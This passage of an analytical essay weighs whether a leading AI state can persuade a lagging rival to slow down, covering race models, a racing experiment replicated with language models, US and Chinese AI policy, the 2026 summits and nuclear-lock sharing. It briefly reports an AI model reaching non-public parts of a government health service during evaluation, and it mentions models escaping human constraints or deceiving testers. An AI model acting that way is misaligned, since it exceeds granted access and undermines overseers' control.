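Suppose that racing against a paused leader raises the laggard's chance from 0.2 to 0.6. Racing is then worth 0.85 × 0.6 − 0.15C, or 0.51 − 0.15C, and pausing is worth 0.2, so the laggard races unless C exceeds 0.31/0.15, or about 2.07. If the leader races against a paused laggard, its chance rises only from 0.8 to 0.95. Racing is then worth 0.8075 − 0.15C and pausing is worth 0.8, so the leader pauses once C exceeds 0.05. Both states face the same danger and value the same things, but a catastrophe would have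 to be about forty times as bad for the laggard to pause, because the laggard has more to gain by racing.

For any C between 0.05 and 2.07, the leader would like a joint pause but the laggard would not join it. Whether the leader would keep pausing while the laggard races is a separate question. Suppose that if both race, their chances return to 0.8 and 0.2, and each independently has a 15 per cent risk of causing a catastrophe, for a combined risk of about 28 per cent. The four thresholds are then as follows.

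| If the rival is | the leader pauses when C exceeds | the laggard pauses when C exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| pausing | 0.05 | 2.07 |
| racing | 1.87 | 0.80 |

With these numbers, the leader stays paused while the laggard races only if C is between 1.87 and 2.07. Below 1.87, the leader would rather race than let the laggard overtake it. Between 0.80 and 1.87, no pair of choices is stable, because the leader wants to match the laggard and the laggard wants to do the opposite of the leader. Below 0.80, both race. A careful leader is therefore more likely to give up its pause than to stay in Subversion for long.

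The thresholds depend heavily on what the laggard believes. If it puts the risk of catastrophe at 2 per cent instead of 15, it keeps racing until C reaches about 19. If it thinks second place is worth half as much as first, it pauses once C exceeds 0.53. C itself depends on how a government compares defeat with extinction, so two governments could agree on every fact about a model and still choose differently. A government that sees defeat as a setback and extinction as the end of everything will choose a C in the hundreds and pause, while one that thinks defeat would be nearly as bad as extinction will put C near zero.

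In Roussel and colleagues' formula, by contrast, a catastrophe follows only if the winning state has been racing, so a laggard that races and loses does no harm. With the example's numbers, this assumption raises the laggard's threshold from 2.07 to about 3.4 and leaves the leader's at 0.05.

In the model, Subversion also requires a fairly wide gap between the two states. In a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty, if the laggard would win one time in ten when both states take equal care, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does once C passes about 1. The laggard keeps racing until C reaches 3.7. If the laggard would instead win four times in ten, the leader will not pause while the laggard races unless C exceeds 6.9. A joint pause is then stable once C reaches 2.1, but a joint race also remains stable until C reaches 6.9, so between those values the outcome depends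 on trust.

The boundary between these cases is close to the point where the gap equals the speed a state gains by racing. In the opening case, the gap was seven months and the tests would take six, which puts the two companies just on the Subversion side. This is a rough comparison, because the model doesn't measure the gap in months.

Restraint is easier when the winner's advantage is smaller. When two states are exactly level, each will join a pause if C exceeds about 1.6. This threshold falls to about 0.8 if the winner's advantage drops from 1 to 0.7, or if technological uncertainty doubles. Fearon's argument that the loser would survive therefore also supports caution, whatever one thinks of the technical risk.

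The exact numbers should be treated with caution. Roussel and colleagues base the 15 per cent on surveys in which 38 to 51 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a disaster on this scale. Those surveys record researchers' opinions, and a government may judge the risk differently. The model also gives both states the same C and lets them choose only once. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which in 2025 called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

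The paper also argues that fear of losing control is growing, which makes a stable pause more likely. Much of its evidence is American and British: polls of Americans, an executive order by President Biden, and the AI safety summit that Britain hosted in 2023. If the leader is American and the laggard Chinese, the Chinese government's fear of a catastrophe matters most in Subversion, and American polls are poor evidence of that.

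### Does a hopeless laggard give up?

A laggard with almost no chance of winning holds back in Stafford and colleagues' model, but under Roussel and colleagues' formulas it races for any C up to about 4, however far behind it is.

The difference comes from whether a losing state can cause a catastrophe. A laggard might raise its chance of winning from 0.02 to 0.08 by racing. If racing can cause a catastrophe whoever wins, the laggard pauses once C, the harm from a catastrophe relative to the value of winning, exceeds 0.32, because it would be running a 15 per cent risk for a slightly better chance of winning. If only a winner can cause a catastrophe, the laggard races until C reaches 4, because it will almost certainly lose and so do no harm.

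Neither assumption fits every state that falls behind. A system that is years behind may be too weak to escape anyone's control, so its makers could race without endangering much. A system that is six months behind can do roughly what the best system could do six months ago, so if that was enough to cause a catastrophe, the trailing system could cause one too. Roussel and colleagues accept that a state might keep building after it has lost, but they leave this for future work. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race is more dangerous when the eventual loser has a larger effect on safety relative to the winner. A state that is far behind may therefore be as reckless as Roussel's formulas suggest, but a state with a more capable system is still the greater worry, even if it is also behind.

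Falling behind has no single effect on safety. A laggard is most likely to cut safety when it is close enough for the saved time to change the result and thinks defeat would be nearly as bad as catastrophe. Doubt about the danger makes the risk look smaller. A careful leader also makes cutting safety more tempting, because the laggard gains most from speed when its rival isn't advancing.

Some models of competing companies give more hopeful results when one company slows down. In Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, three equal companies race, and when one adopts the pace that a common rule would set, the others slow down part of the way. Gan also describes a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms can race forever if the risk is low but not if it is high, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to hold back. We can learn little from either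 result about a state that starts well behind.

### Testing the models on people

There is little direct evidence about how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited participants online and had them play in pairs, each running a company. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it one and a half. Unsafe also earned more immediately, for example 2.4 units instead of 1 when the rival chose Safe.

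After the fifth round, each further round had a one in five chance of being the last. The company in front at the end won 100 units. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything, a risk the loser did not face. This risk increased with the number of times the winner had chosen Unsafe. If it had chosen Unsafe every time, the risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

Even at a maximum of 90 per cent, a player does slightly better by matching a reckless rival than by staying safe. Over nine rounds, the average length of a game, a player whose rival always chooses Unsafe can expect about 7 units from always choosing Unsafe and about 5 from always choosing Safe. If the rival always chooses Safe, however, Safe brings about 59 units and Unsafe only 12. The game therefore resembles the Trust world, where the best choice depends on what the other side will do.

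Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions, and both failed. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but found no difference. They also expected a player's general appetite for risk, measured with a separate task, to predict Unsafe choices, but it did not. After seeing early results, they added a third group with a 10 per cent maximum. Judging by the signs of the paper's statistics, this group seems to have chosen Unsafe more often than the other two, although one caption in the paper gives the opposite result.

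The results that support the race models come from an exploratory analysis that the researchers did after these failures. It covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, from the second round onwards. The odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high when their rival had just done so (coefficients of 0.607 to 0.863, depending on what else the regression includes). Players who had opened with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later, though this link is weaker.

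The finding about falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is shakier. In the fullest regression, the odds of an Unsafe choice fall by about a quarter for each step a player is ahead and rise by about a third for each step behind (coefficient −0.296 per step ahead, p = 0.048). But this applies only when both players chose Safe in the previous round. After their own Unsafe choice, players who are ahead are, if anything, more likely to choose Unsafe again. When the researchers leave the first-round choice out of the regression, the coefficient shrinks to −0.238 and is no longer statistically significant. In simpler regressions, which assume that position matters equally whatever the players did last, the coefficient is slightly positive, at 0.065 to 0.106.

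Players get ahead by choosing Unsafe, so a reckless player will often be in front and a cautious one behind. This makes the effect of position hard to separate from the habits that produced it. The same problem affects the finding about rivals, since two reckless players in one pair will seem to be copying each other. Fernández Domingos and Han also ran the kind of regression they had originally planned, which allows each pair its own general level of recklessness. In that regression, the coefficient for a rival's Unsafe choice fell to 0.282 (p = 0.057), and the coefficient for being ahead was −0.286 (p = 0.064). Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading their main results as cause and effect.

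The experiment offers modest support for the idea that one state's recklessness encourages another's, but very little evidence about how states respond to falling behind. The participants were individuals playing for small sums, and 44 per cent of them were from South Africa. Governments decide over months, with advisers and intelligence services, and China could not make up a deficit in compute with a few bold moves. A more serious difference is that a setback in the experiment harmed only the player who had taken the risk, whereas the leader in an AI race also has to fear a rival's accident. An experiment in which one player's setback could harm everyone would be a better test, and it might well produce more caution.

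In August 2026 a larger group that included both researchers repeated the game with language models as players. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models with the human participants over the first five rounds. The humans chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 83 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Each model's behaviour varied far less than the people's.

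The models did not react consistently to being behind. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 per cent of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead, and 33 per cent when it was last. When the prompt described the company's executive as fond of risk, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63 per cent) than when last (50 per cent). GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85 per cent of the time in any position.

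Some models may have failed to track their position in the race. Pham and colleagues tested whether a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, could follow the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but it worked out the current state of the race in only 37 per cent of tests and the expected payoff in 17 per cent. Larger models probably do better, but without a similar check, researchers cannot tell whether a model gambled because it was behind or because it had misread the state of the race.

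## Do the United States and China behave as the race models assume?

The race models assume that both countries want the same prize, that each expects the other to race for it, and that a country speeds up by cutting safety. The United States and China may not fit these assumptions. Beijing may want something other than the first superintelligence, Washington may misjudge what Beijing is doing, and either can speed up by building data centres without changing its safety rules.

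An American misjudgement of China could matter a great deal. In the last section's example, C stood for how bad a catastrophe is relative to how good a win is. A leader that expects its rival to pause will pause too if C exceeds 0.05, but a leader that expects its rival to race will pause only if C exceeds 1.87. Suppose China fears catastrophe more, with a C of 3 against America's 1. China would pause whatever it expected the United States to do, and the United States would pause too if it expected that. But if the American government was convinced that China was racing, it would race anyway.

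### What is each country trying to win?

The Trump administration called its AI Action Plan of July 2025 *Winning the Race* and compared the contest to the space race. According to the plan, whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem", meaning chips, models and applications, will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. This is a broader goal than being first to superintelligence, so the plan promotes American AI exports and faster adoption by businesses and government agencies, along with new data centres and lighter regulation.

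Trump has since put more emphasis on the most advanced AI. He now prefers to call AI "super intelligence", or SI, and the White House announced in September 2026 that China had agreed to use the term, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). China still uses "artificial intelligence" in its own statements.

Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, emphasised in testimony in April 2026 that Beijing focuses on applying AI across the economy. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets of more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. A government with that aim needs AI models that are cheap, good enough and widely available. A factory loses little by running a six-month-old model, so second place is worth much more to such a government than it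 is in a winner-takes-all race model.

But China may stress applications partly because it lacks the compute for much else. If so, a larger supply of chips could change its aims. Its companies also have their own aims. The founders of DeepSeek and Moonshot both talk of building AGI, and they could try without an order from Beijing.

### American safety policy

Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI safety on his first day back in office. The Action Plan includes some safety work, but none that requires developers to delay anything. It proposes research on interpretability, which means finding out how a model arrives at its answers, and assigns CAISI to test frontier models for national security risks.

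The administration has also tried to stop states from imposing their own obligations. In December 2025 Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, arguing that America is in a race with its adversaries. Officials invoke China in much the same way each time. Bessent said that America could not pause because China would not. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump said in September 2026 that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Officials who argue this way can reject a $25 million test as easily as a two-year ban, because they don't have to estimate how much either would reduce America's lead.

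Many Americans don't accept that competition with China rules out regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That September, California enacted a law that requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

The leading companies have also slowed down, which the administration says America can't risk doing. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI scaled back his company's development too, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Amodei warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. Altman wrote that no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness, which suggests that he had his domestic rivals in mind as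 much as China. Neither man made the slowdown conditional on a Chinese one. It is unclear how much time the companies gave up, so this is weak evidence that they would accept a delay that seriously set them back. It does count against the idea that a leader under pressure never slows down.

Some members of Congress want to go much further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to a November article in *Reason*, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. Such proposals may receive more consideration because Republicans lost ground in the November midterm elections, but Trump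 could veto any of them. A ban would also bind only developers under American law, and its opponents will certainly ask what happens if China continues development.

### Chinese safety policy

China regulates AI services more tightly than the US federal government does. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms if the service could influence public opinion. China, the laggard in the models' terms, therefore already imposes a safety burden that the US federal government does not.

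These rules mostly address a different danger, however. A technical standard from 2024 lists 31 risks that companies should test for, most of which concern forbidden political content, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of personal rights. A chatbot can pass every such test and still comply with a request for a working software exploit, as CAISI found that GLM-5.2 does. The 2023 measures also exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public. OpenBrain, the fictional developer in *AI 2027*, did not release its most dangerous systems to the public, so this exemption would have covered them.

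Chinese regulators also make concessions to industry. The first draft of their rules, in April 2023, would have required companies to ensure that their models' output was true and accurate. The final version set an easier requirement, that companies take effective measures to improve accuracy.

More recent statements come closer to expressing the fear of losing control. On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as the news site ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*. Such standards could apply to a model during training, before its public release. The same month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping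 human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

Party officials can read the essay as permission to take the subject seriously, which has some value in China, but it doesn't delay anyone's training run. Two months earlier, the state security minister was still warning about hostile people using AI, so Chinese officials probably disagree about which danger comes first. The planned standards will be better evidence once officials have written them and a company has had to hold back a model to comply.

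### Three summits and an incident channel

Before 2026 the two governments had held one round of official AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024. That November Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and AI got little attention. The Next Web reported that on the flight home he confirmed AI guardrails had been on the agenda but had nothing of substance to announce. According to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, neither government's summary of the meeting explicitly mentioned the competition over technology. The summit created a Board of Trade to negotiate tariffs on goods that neither side considers sensitive, which an analysis from CFR, an American foreign policy institute, says left AI and advanced chips "outside the room". Chinese commentary was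 more positive. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credits the meeting with making the approach to AI questions more pragmatic, and a contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* counted the launch of new institutions among the summit's profound but less noticed achievements.

AI entered the formal talks in September, when the two sides held their first AI dialogue during the eighth round of trade negotiations, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it, according to *在中美经贸磋商机制下，双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026), an account of the same briefing in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻. Both men handle economic policy. Their existing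 working relationship may have helped the talks to start, but neither would be an obvious choice to discuss why a model deceives its testers.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. According to the Chinese account in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The American account was nearly identical but called the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". The Associated Press found no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts it quoted thought the small steps were worth having (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) say in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*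 that the leaders finished without a formal AI agreement.

The channel can be compared to the Cold War hotline, but the two governments have not publicly said when to use it. OpenAI has disclosed that one of its models got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service in June 2026, during internal training and evaluation. It is unclear whether Washington should have told Beijing about that incident or about the break-in at Hugging Face. A government may also hesitate to report such incidents because doing so would reveal what its companies' models can do. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. California's law, by contrast, describes which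 incidents developers must report and gives them 15 days to do so, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

Chinese officials seem to have known how much remained to be settled. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, reports that somebody involved in the negotiations said time had been very short in September and the specifics would have to wait for November. It proposes that the two sides define a major risk and a serious loss of control, then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen to a side that fails to report. It also calls for more countries to have a say. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include exchanging best practices for testing advanced models before their release. That is the closest either government has come to a regular way of passing on safety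 advice.

It is doubtful whether the November exchange took place. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date. Two days later, Trump and Xi met for an hour at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, and AI came up. But on 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in Caixin by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, still described the dialogue as scheduled for that month. Neither government seems to have publicised any separate meeting between officials, and no agreed definitions or reporting rules have emerged.

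According to the American side, the leaders' own conversation produced two loose commitments. Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Bessent then said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The official Chinese account is vaguer and does not mention guardrails or military operations. In it, Xi calls for better coordination against AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control, and Trump calls for cooperation on super intelligence (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026).

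The two sides have announced no agreement on a common standard for testing models, rules for what developers must do before releasing them, limits on training, inspections or a plan for a pause. They also disagree about who should make the rules. China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for AI governance, alongside its talks with Washington, according to a foreign ministry spokesman in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Three days before the two leaders met, his administration had tightened its restrictions on chip sales to China. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade,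 tech disputes linger*, reports that the warmth between them did not resolve that dispute. Their next meeting should be in Miami in mid-December.

Even a perfect incident channel would not help the American company in the opening case. That company found a fault in testing, before anything had gone wrong, and wanted its rival to test longer. Abiri notes that incident reports only help after the event, so he thinks the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before release.

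### One race or several?

People who think the race is real and decisive can make their case without showing that Beijing has a secret plan for superintelligence, even if China currently cares more about factories. A government can change its intentions in a week, while data centres and research teams take years to build. A model that runs a factory can also look for vulnerabilities in a power company's software. Bessent argued after Shenzhen that an American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which he said people were already using in cyberattacks. If AI comes to do most AI research, a lead of a few months might grow until nobody could close it.

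The claim that the race is decisive depends mostly on that last step, and the record doesn't support it. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023. If leads compounded, the lag should have grown. Compounding may begin only once AI does nearly all of the research, in which case the record is little evidence either way. But then the cases for hurrying and for slowing down both depend on forecasts.

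Others hold that the two countries are running different races. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence that the Chinese state was driving towards superintelligence, and that talk of a race could help start one. Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) gives a historical reason to take China's emphasis on adoption seriously. It argues that the countries that gained most from past industrial revolutions were those that spread a new technology through their whole economy, often without having invented it. Elsewhere Ding has argued that China is rather bad at spreading technology, so its adoption targets may be better evidence of its ambitions than of its prospects.

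China's behaviour fits this second view better. Its leading companies publish their models' weights, which would be odd if first place were worth everything, though it makes some sense for a company that is behind, since free models reduce the leader's revenue. They must also register a service before launching it. A state racing as fast as it could would probably have concentrated its scarce chips in one project and exempted that project from registration. A secret project could exist, and outsiders would struggle to find it, but the public evidence is far too weak to show that China would never pause.

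The United States and China still compete for many of the same customers and seek many of the same military capabilities. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both have professed the value of AI for global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult. The race models fit the stated policy of the United States fairly well but that of China rather poorly.

### How much of its lead would safety cost the United States?

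Scott Alexander argued in a 2025 essay on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that even if the race is real and the lead matters, safety rules would barely reduce America's lead. He estimated that current and likely future rules would together use up about 2 per cent of America's compute, including an allowance for staff and delay. He put America's compute advantage over China at tenfold, worth a lead of one to two years.

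The result is easier to judge in days. If each tenfold increase in compute moves progress forward by T months, giving up a share s of compute delays progress by T × log₁₀(1/(1 − s)) months.

| Safety cost | Lead lost if tenfold compute is worth 12 months | Lead lost if it is worth 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent of compute | 3 days | 6 days |
| 10 per cent of compute | 17 days | 33 days |
| 50 per cent of compute | 3.6 months | 7.2 months |
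| Waiting six months | 6 months | 6 months |

So the rules Alexander had in mind would shorten the American lead by less than a week. If his figures were off by a factor of four, the loss would still be under a month. Chinese models are closer than the compute ratio implies, but the loss is small on that assumption too. If ten times the compute is worth only seven months, 2 per cent of the compute is worth about two days. A safety rule might even protect the lead, for example by making a company guard its model weights against theft. This seems to me a nearly conclusive reply to people who cite China against every safety bill.

 

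The estimate is weaker for measures that take time. Alexander converts everything into money and compute, but a company can't recover six months of waiting by spending more. On his own assumptions, a six-month delay would reduce America's lead as much as giving up between 44 and 68 per cent of its compute. It would also use up most of the seven-month gap between actual models. This isn't a mistake, since he was answering objections to particular bills, but his 2 per cent estimate is not evidence that a pause would have little effect on the lead.

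Compute may also stop being the right measure. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the safer model speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for the untrustworthy one. Choosing the safer model gives up about 70 per cent of the speed, and a budget for testing would not include that loss. The allowance for staff and delay is uncertain too, since it comes from conversations with people at AI companies. If the scarce resource is the attention of a few dozen senior researchers, a rule that takes 1 per cent of the budget could use a much larger share of their time.

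### Which state is more likely to refuse?

The public record of the two governments looks more like the reverse of the last section's example, in which the leader was easy to persuade and the laggard was hard to persuade. In February 2025, China signed the joint statement of the Paris AI summit, and the United States declined to. Since then, the United States has rejected global regulation and ruled out a pause, while China has asked for common rules and warned in a Party journal about systems that escape control. Today the United States is more likely than China to refuse advice to slow down or to accept binding limits that both countries share.

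This can fit the models, in which a leader refuses when it is sure that its rival will race or thinks defeat is nearly as bad as catastrophe. Some of the administration's statements suggest both. A different president or Congress could quickly change the answer. American companies have been more willing to slow down than their government.

Beijing also gives up little by calling for restraint. Each country gains when its rival slows down, whether it is ahead or behind, so a Chinese call for restraint deserves the same suspicion as an American one. China has been less agreeable about proposals that affect its armed forces. In 2024 it declined to endorse a blueprint for responsible military AI that the United States supported. It would probably refuse advice that required letting American testers into its data centres, or advice from an American company that it could not check for itself. No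 American government has yet offered China a joint pause with mutual inspections, so nobody knows whether Beijing would accept one.

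## Would the laggard accept safety methods if the leader offered them?

A leader that cannot persuade a laggard to wait can instead ask it to use safety methods the leader provides. In the opening case, the American company could give the Chinese company its new test and any fix it had found for the fault, and let that company decide when to use them. The closest historical precedent comes from nuclear weapons. From the 1960s to the 2000s, American officials repeatedly had to decide whether to help a rival keep control of its bombs.

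### Locks for a rival's bombs

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon, meant mainly to stop unauthorized people from using it. The arming circuit stays disconnected until someone enters the right code, so the weapon cannot go off as designed without it. Later versions disable the weapon after several wrong codes, and designers bury them deep in the warhead so that a thief would have to take the warhead apart to bypass the lock. An environmental sensing device guards mainly against accidents. It keeps the circuit disconnected until it detects the conditions of a real attack, such as the acceleration of a missile launch.

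Few pieces of safety advice are as easy to accept as the advice to install these two devices. Neither makes a weapon less destructive. A state that installs them spends some money and perhaps loses a little speed in a crisis, but it gains firmer control over its own officers. The leader has a selfish reason to offer them, since a rogue Soviet missile would probably have landed in America.

Jeffrey Ding compared four American decisions about sharing such devices in a 2024 article, *Keep your enemies safer*.

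| Possible recipient | Years | Method | Contact between engineers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–63 | Basic | Hardly needed | Shared |
| China | 1990–99 | Complex | Some, under close supervision | Withheld |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex | Very little | Withheld |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex | Frequent, over many years | Shared |

The Soviet case was the simplest. Kennedy's officials wanted Moscow to put locks on its weapons, as they were starting to do with their own. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks in a speech at an arms control conference in Michigan. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites this case and notes that Americans could explain an early permissive action link (PAL) without revealing anything sensitive about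 a weapon. A Soviet engineer who heard that a combination lock could interrupt a bomb's arming circuit could design one without further help.

By the 1990s the locks were part of the warhead's design, so engineers could not explain how to fit one without discussing the warhead. Ding's theory is that engineers can share a simple method by describing it, but a complex one depends on know-how they cannot fully write down, so engineers from the two sides have to meet repeatedly and each side has to trust the other. The donor must trust that its lessons will not reveal how its own warheads work or how to defeat its own locks, and the recipient must trust that the visiting engineers will not find or create a weakness in its weapons.

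According to a 2007 *New York Times* report, the Bush administration spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan secure its arsenal but withheld the technology for PAL locks. Some American officials worried about teaching Pakistan too much, while Pakistanis suspected that American parts would contain a hidden "kill switch" that Washington could use to turn their weapons off. The suspicion was reasonable, because such locks are designed to stop a bomb from working. By contrast, American and Russian weapons laboratories had been visiting each other since 1992, and a 1994 agreement let the two countries exchange technical information on warhead safety.

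However, contact between engineers may not explain the difference. Russia had carried out 715 nuclear tests and China about 45, so the Americans could talk to the Russians as equals, whereas China had much more to learn from any conversation. American officials also feared losing track of Russian weapons after the Soviet Union collapsed. Four cases are too few to tell which explanation is right. If the size of the gap was the reason, the record is discouraging for AI, because the United States shared its complex methods with a peer and withheld them from the two states that were behind.

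### A laggard that was eager to learn

Siegfried Hecker directed the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997 and helped start its cooperation with China. His history, Hecker (2026), *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, describes China as a latecomer to nuclear science that was "eager to learn". He is defending a programme he championed, but much of what he reports counts against the view that laggards don't want safety.

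In the early 1980s China let Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, walk through the tunnels of its nuclear test site at Lop Nur, which no Westerner had visited before. Chinese specialists asked him for help with PALs. He took the request back to Washington, where Department of Energy officials refused, saying the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow it. That reason was doubtful, because the treaty's ban on helping other countries make nuclear weapons is meant to prevent new nuclear states, and the treaty counts China as an existing nuclear state. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted.

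By 1994 Hecker and his colleagues had concluded that China built its warheads mainly to be reliable and depended on careful handling to keep them safe. The warheads apparently lacked "one-point safety", a design property that prevents an accidental explosion at any single point in the surrounding explosive from setting off a significant nuclear blast. China's weapons scientists said they were particularly interested in working together on safer designs, and Hecker recommended including this in a joint programme.

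That July, the State Department approved a programme but confined it to nonproliferation and the protection of nuclear materials. Officials from six government bodies supervised it. Hecker writes that the American laboratories lost their close ties with the Chinese weapons designers as a result. Joint projects began in 1997, and in June 1998 the two sides spent a week in Beijing demonstrating a complete system for guarding and accounting for nuclear material.

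The programme ended within a year. In January 1999 a congressional committee under Christopher Cox reported, at first in secret, that China had stolen the designs of America's most advanced warheads. A panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained secret design information by spying, but thought China had more likely used it to inform its own designs than to copy American ones. The informant who exposed the theft had come forward in 1995, two years before the joint projects began, so those projects can't have been the source. Jeremiah's panel said that scientific contacts could be valuable for safety, but few people in Washington listened. American agencies discouraged contact, and China broke off contact with the American laboratories.

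Both sides later tried to revive the work. In 2004 the Chinese general in charge of nuclear weapons research, Qian Shaojun, asked for a letter saying that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. The head of the American nuclear weapons agency, Linton Brooks, could get the Bush administration to accept "legal" but not "beneficial". The general refused to compromise, because the Cox Report had humiliated China's weapons scientists, whose friends and relatives had begun to think of them as copyists. Cooperation between the weapons laboratories never resumed.

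China did accept American help with civilian nuclear security. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American laboratories helped Chinese agencies better protect 11 facilities that held radioactive material and remove thousands of radiation sources. Chinese experts had at first told Hecker that nuclear terrorism was not a problem in China, and it took several visits and workshops to change their minds. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes later work at Stanford, which continued on similar subjects from 2014 to 2020. So persuasion sometimes worked, though it took years and depended on people who already knew each other. It also concerned a threat from terrorists, which neither government had to blame on the other.

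The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear dangers, says strategic competition has derailed official engagement between the United States and China on nuclear security (NTI, 2026). But experts from both countries still met in July 2026 at a training centre near Beijing that their governments had opened together ten years earlier.

### Who refused?

In the Chinese case, the laggard asked for the locks and the leader refused, whereas the race models suggest a willing leader and a reluctant laggard. Pakistan fits the models better, although there the two sides' suspicions reinforced each other. China did break off contact in 1999, but after a public accusation of theft, not because safety was slowing its weapons programme.

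The premise that laggards refuse safety is therefore too broad. A laggard has good reason to refuse advice that would slow it down, but much less reason to refuse a method it can adopt while continuing to race. China wanted safer warheads, but it did not stop testing to get them. During the week Hecker's delegation spent at China's main weapons laboratory in October 1994, the laboratory tested a device for a new generation of warheads without telling its guests. The United States and Russia had already suspended testing.

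His hosts had told him that they needed a few more tests to improve safety. This seems to have been true, since one test in the last series used explosives much less likely to go off by accident. But the same series also gave China smaller, lighter warheads, several of which could later fit on one missile. A rival's sincere request for help with safety can also be part of an effort to catch up.

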